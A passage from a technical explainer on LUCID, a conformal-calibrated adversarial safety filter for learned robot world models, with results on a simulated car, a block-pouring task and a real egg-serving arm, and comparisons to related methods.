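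*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) had already computed safety filters in a latent space, so that a robot could avoid failures that are hard to model, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Seo and Bajcsy point out that such filters evaluate an action by its average predicted outcome. The filters may therefore allow an action that usually works but sometimes fails.

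An adversary can exploit the spread of the model's predictions by shifting them towards the worse outcomes. If the egg slipped early in some recorded runs and late in others, the model learns a wide distribution. That distribution reflects the friction, even though no number in the latent state represents friction. But most changes to a latent state have no physical meaning. Two states with similar numbers may represent scenes that no action could connect, and the model may assign a high probability to a state that no real scene would produce.

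### A car whose steering may reverse

Seo and Bajcsy illustrate the problem with a simulated car that moves at 1 metre per second and must stay out of a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres. Every 0.05 seconds, the controller chooses a turning rate of up to 1.25 radians per second, and a hidden disturbance may reverse the turn. The world model learns only from images of the car.

A full turn to the right changes the heading by $1.25 \times 0.05 = 0.0625$ radians, or about 3.6°. After this command, the car points either 3.6° further right or 3.6° further left. An unchanged heading is exactly halfway between these outcomes and cannot occur, but a limit based on distance from the average heading would include it whenever it included both of them.

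Driving straight leaves the adversary with nothing to reverse. If $g$ is the slope of the safety value with respect to the heading, $a$ the turning rate and $\delta = \pm 1$ the disturbance, steering contributes

$$\max_a \min_{\delta}\; g\,\delta\,a = \max_a\, (-|g\,a|) = 0$$

The controller's best action is $a = 0$. A car on a straight path past the circle is therefore safe whatever the disturbance does. An adversary that can change the latent state freely can still make the world model predict that this car will swerve into the circle, and a filter trained against that adversary would reject a safe action.

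### Two limits on the imagined outcome

LUCID's first limit uses the KL divergence, the measure of difference between distributions that also defines illusory attacks. If $f(z,a)$ is the learned prediction from latent state $z$ and action $a$, and $f^d(z,a)$ is the prediction after the adversary has changed it, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f^d(z,a)\,\Vert\, f(z,a)\big) \le \epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

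If the model predicts a single number with a normal distribution, shifting the mean by $m$ while keeping the standard deviation $\sigma$ fixed gives a divergence of $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A limit of 2 therefore lets the adversary shift the mean by up to two standard deviations. This is a small shift where recorded outcomes were nearly always the same and a larger one where they varied. An ordinary distance limit would allow the same shift everywhere.

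The second limit excludes unfamiliar states. Another network learns how densely the training data fill each region of the latent space and gives states in sparse regions a high score $s(z')$. The disturbed prediction's score may exceed the out-of-distribution threshold $\epsilon_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ only with a small probability. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy) earlier used a calibrated threshold of this kind to keep the robot away from states where the model is unreliable. LUCID also applies one to the adversary, which could otherwise win through disturbances that produce unrealistic predictions.

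### Conformal prediction

Both thresholds come from conformal prediction, which can turn any measure of error into a limit that new data will respect with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the general method. LUCID applies it as follows:

1. Set aside some recorded runs that no network has trained on.
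2. At each step of a run, measure the KL divergence between the encoder's result for the next image and the model's prediction. Keep the largest value in the run.
3. Sort these values and choose one near the top as $\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$.
4. Do the same with the unfamiliarity scores to get $\epsilon_{\mathrm{OOD}}$.

For the car, Seo and Bajcsy set aside 1,000 runs and accepted an error rate of 1%, which makes the limit the 991st smallest value. The guarantee assumes that a new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. The new run's value is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, so the probability that it stays within the limit is at least 991/1,001, or 99%. Each run contributes only one value because successive steps of the same run are related and therefore not exchangeable.

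The egg task had only 50 calibration runs. Even if the largest of the 50 values becomes the limit, the guaranteed coverage of new runs is 50/51, or about 98%. This figure is an average over all possible calibration sets. Seo and Bajcsy give a formula by which about one set in twenty would produce a limit that covers less than 94% of new runs.

### Searching for the action and the worst outcome together

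The adversary is a network that receives the model's prediction and outputs a change to it. For a safety filter, it learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[V(z') + \lambda_1\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}\big]_+ + \lambda_2\big[s(z') - \epsilon_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big]_+\Big]$$

Here $z'$ is the next latent state after the disturbance, $V$ is the safety value, the $\lambda$s are positive weights, and $[x]_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The controller learns to maximise $V$. As in the safety games on four-legged robots, $V$ is based on the worst moment of a run, and the adversary updates more often than the controller. All this training happens inside the world model.

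The penalties make both limits soft. The adversary gains by slightly exceeding a limit if this greatly lowers the safety value. Calibration therefore sets where the penalties begin but does not strictly confine the adversary.

### How close the car came to the exact answer

The car has only three state variables, so Seo and Bajcsy could compute the true unsafe states on a grid and check each filter against them. They ran a second version in which the steering works but a disturbance moves the car at up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. The table gives the share of safe states that each filter rejected and the share of unsafe states that it accepted.

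| Method | Reversed steering: safe rejected | Reversed steering: unsafe accepted | Shifted position: safe rejected | Shifted position: unsafe accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.6% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Worst of ten samples | 5.7% | 2.6% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| LUCID | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| LUCID, no detector | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| LUCID, half the KL limit | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
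| LUCID, twice the KL limit | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| LUCID, ordinary distance | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

Taking the worst of ten samples worked about as well as LUCID when the steering had two possible outcomes, because ten samples will often include both. This sampling method rejected far more safe states when the disturbance was continuous.

Seo and Bajcsy then used each filter to correct 1,000 runs, half of which would otherwise have failed under the worst disturbance. With LUCID, 3.8% failed under reversed steering and 2.1% under shifted position. With the filter that used average predictions, 11.4% and 21.8% failed, respectively.

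The rows with altered KL limits are the best evidence for calibrating the limit. But the conformal guarantee only ensures that the limit is large enough, so a limit twice as large would also satisfy it. The evidence that the calibrated limit was also small enough comes from experiments with this car.

In another test, Seo and Bajcsy trained the adversary to help the controller. This should reproduce a car whose steering always works, although every training run had included steering reversals. LUCID's filter wrongly accepted 5.9% of the unsafe states. Without the detector, it wrongly accepted 31.8%, because the helpful disturbance led the world model to predict escapes that the car could not have made.

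### Pouring a block under varying physics

In the next task, a simulated Franka arm had to tilt one block so that a second block on top of it slid onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness changed from run to run, and the robot could not observe them. Seo and Bajcsy tested each filter on 2,000 runs with each of two controllers, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating successful runs.

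| Filter | Reinforcement learning: success | Failure | Imitation: success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Average prediction | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Worst of several samples | 46% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| LUCID, no detector | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

Without the detector, the adversary made nearly everything look dangerous, and the filter never let the robot finish.

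They also replayed 100 successful sequences of human commands under 20 physical settings each. With no filter, 10 of the 100 sequences avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 77 under LUCID. But the share of successful runs rose only from 33% to 34%. More than half of the runs under LUCID ended with the block neither dropped nor delivered, probably because the replayed commands no longer suited the scene once the filter had intervened.

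### Serving eggs with a real arm

In the hardware experiment, a Franka Research 3 arm served the egg, guided by two cameras and its joint readings. Seo and Bajcsy collected 900 runs in which a person controlled the arm, and labelled each frame in which the egg had fallen or flipped. They varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with Scotch tape or heavy-duty tape.

To test the filter, Seo and Bajcsy replayed 20 successful and 30 failed command sequences on all three surfaces, for 150 replays per filter. LUCID had fewer failures than the average-prediction filter and kept more sequences safe on every surface. They reported that failures fell from 44% to 13%, but did not state which trials these percentages cover, or whether 44% is the rate with no filter or with the average-prediction filter. The percentages are consistent with the 150 replays, where they would correspond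 to 66 and 20 failures. If they do come from the replays, they do not measure the failure rate in ordinary operation, because 30 of the 50 sequences had been chosen as failures.

They also ran the filters on two learned controllers, with 20 trials each and Scotch tape on the spatula. LUCID raised the success rate more than the average-prediction filter did.

LUCID can also help a robot choose between actions. The controller in this test was π0.5, a large pretrained model that Seo and Bajcsy had fine-tuned on 300 successful runs. It proposed eight sequences, each with 16 actions and lasting about a second. The world model predicted a bad but plausible outcome for each sequence, and the robot carried out the one whose outcome scored best. The score combined the predicted safety margin with a vision-language model's rating of the decoded images.

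Success rose from 7 of 20 trials (35%) to 14 of 20 (70%). If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Choosing actions by average predictions did no better than the unassisted controller. An adversary without the detector produced imagined failures for safe and risky actions alike, which made its scores less useful for choosing between them.

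### What the decoded images explain

The decoder lets an engineer see the adversary's imagined outcomes. In the block task, LUCID's image shows the upper block sliding off the tilted one. Without the detector, the image shows the block falling in a physically impossible way. Anyone can judge these pictures, which is rarely true of a learned adversary's outputs. But they are a few selected examples, like the arrows that Pinto and colleagues drew for RARL, and nobody counted how many of LUCID's imagined outcomes were physically possible.

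A decoded image can also look more plausible than the latent state behind it. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its predictions could look convincing while departing from the true physics. For an unfamiliar maze, for example, the predicted image might show the player and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. An engineer who saw only the image would find nothing wrong. LUCID's adversary and controller both work with the latent state, so the image may leave out the feature that made the outcome look dangerous.

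Hansen and Wang propose a label-free check that decodes a predicted state, encodes the resulting image again and measures how far the new latent state is from the original. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, this distance tracked the model's prediction error. Seo and Bajcsy suggest improving LUCID by detecting such hallucinations, and the same check could flag disturbed predictions whose images are misleading.

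Even an accurate image shows the outcome but not its cause. When Seo and Bajcsy fixed all the physical parameters in the block task, LUCID still did better than the average-prediction filter, with 81% success against 60% for the controller trained by reinforcement learning. Friction and mass did not vary, so the adversary must have represented either details that the cameras could not resolve or errors in the model. In the thesis *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models*, Seo (2026) separates the model's lack of knowledge from real randomness in outcomes. More data would reduce only the first, but the picture of a flipped egg does not show which of the two it reflects.

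A related method, *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026), states the adversary's aim in words. It uses models that generate video from random noise. An engineer writes a prompt such as "the coffee beans spill", and the method adjusts the noise until a vision-language model finds the event in the video. A penalty keeps the noise statistically ordinary, because unusual noise produces implausible videos. On driving and manipulation models, the method raised the share of bad outcomes detected from 54% to 94%. However, the prompt does not give the physical reason for the spill.

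### What the calibration guarantee covers

The guarantee is that most new real runs will stay within the limits, provided they resemble the calibration runs. The limits may also include outcomes that are impossible. Seo and Bajcsy add that coverage is an average over all situations, so it may be worse in some of them, and that it may weaken as the adversary steers the imagined run away from the recorded data. The filter's interventions can cause a similar problem on the real robot by leading it to states that the calibration runs seldom reached.

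The largest gap in calibration from data is rare causes, such as someone bumping the arm. A fault that occurs once in a thousand runs has about a 40% chance of being absent from all 900 egg runs, and the adversary cannot produce an outcome that the world model never learned to represent. An expert who writes down a force limit can include a bump that nobody has recorded. Calibration can also exclude events that did happen. For the car, the KL limit was set so that nine of the 1,000 calibration runs exceeded it, although each had a real cause in the simulator.

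The limits also apply to each step separately. In the version of the car that Seo and colleagues used for StressDream, steering is reversed at random in a fifth of steps. An adversary that needs ten reversals in a row therefore relies on an event with a probability of $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, even though each step is plausible. With the egg, the spatula's surface stays the same for a whole run, but the two limits allow the imagined friction to change from one step to the next. The model's memory of the last eight steps, about half a second, may enforce some consistency. LUCID therefore does best on the tests of size and combination, where recorded outcomes are a good guide, and is weaker on rate and information.

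A calibrated filter may also refuse many safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If one cell contains nine safe examples and one unsafe one, and another contains 11 safe examples, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse nine of the 20 safe examples to exclude the unsafe one. In a visual navigation task, they compared three filters that used safety labels differently but had the same conformal guarantee. The filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, refused the fewest safe actions. However, no encoder can recover what the cameras do not record, such as a thin film of oil.

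### Planning against every calibrated error

LUCID's adversary is a trained network and may miss the worst outcome within its limits. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) avoids that risk by using no adversary. Its method, SLS², uses conformal prediction to calibrate a set of possible prediction errors around each latent state. It then jointly plans actions and feedback corrections that keep every state these errors could lead to within the learned safe region. Hsu and colleagues used the same principle for their simulated car.

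In simulation, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle for 35 random starting positions and goals. SLS² avoided the obstacle in every trial and also reached the goal in 89% of them. The same planner without the allowance for errors avoided the obstacle in 69% to 78% of trials, depending on whether it had to stay near familiar states. A latent safety filter of the kind Nakamura and colleagues introduced avoided it in only 37%.

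The method's guarantee requires the feedback to work for every error in the set, and Nath and colleagues check this with a linear approximation of the learned dynamics. The guarantee also assumes that single steps are exchangeable with the calibration steps, which Seo and Bajcsy avoid assuming by calibrating on whole runs. On real robot arms, Nath and colleagues tested only the basic planner, without the calibrated errors or the obstacle.
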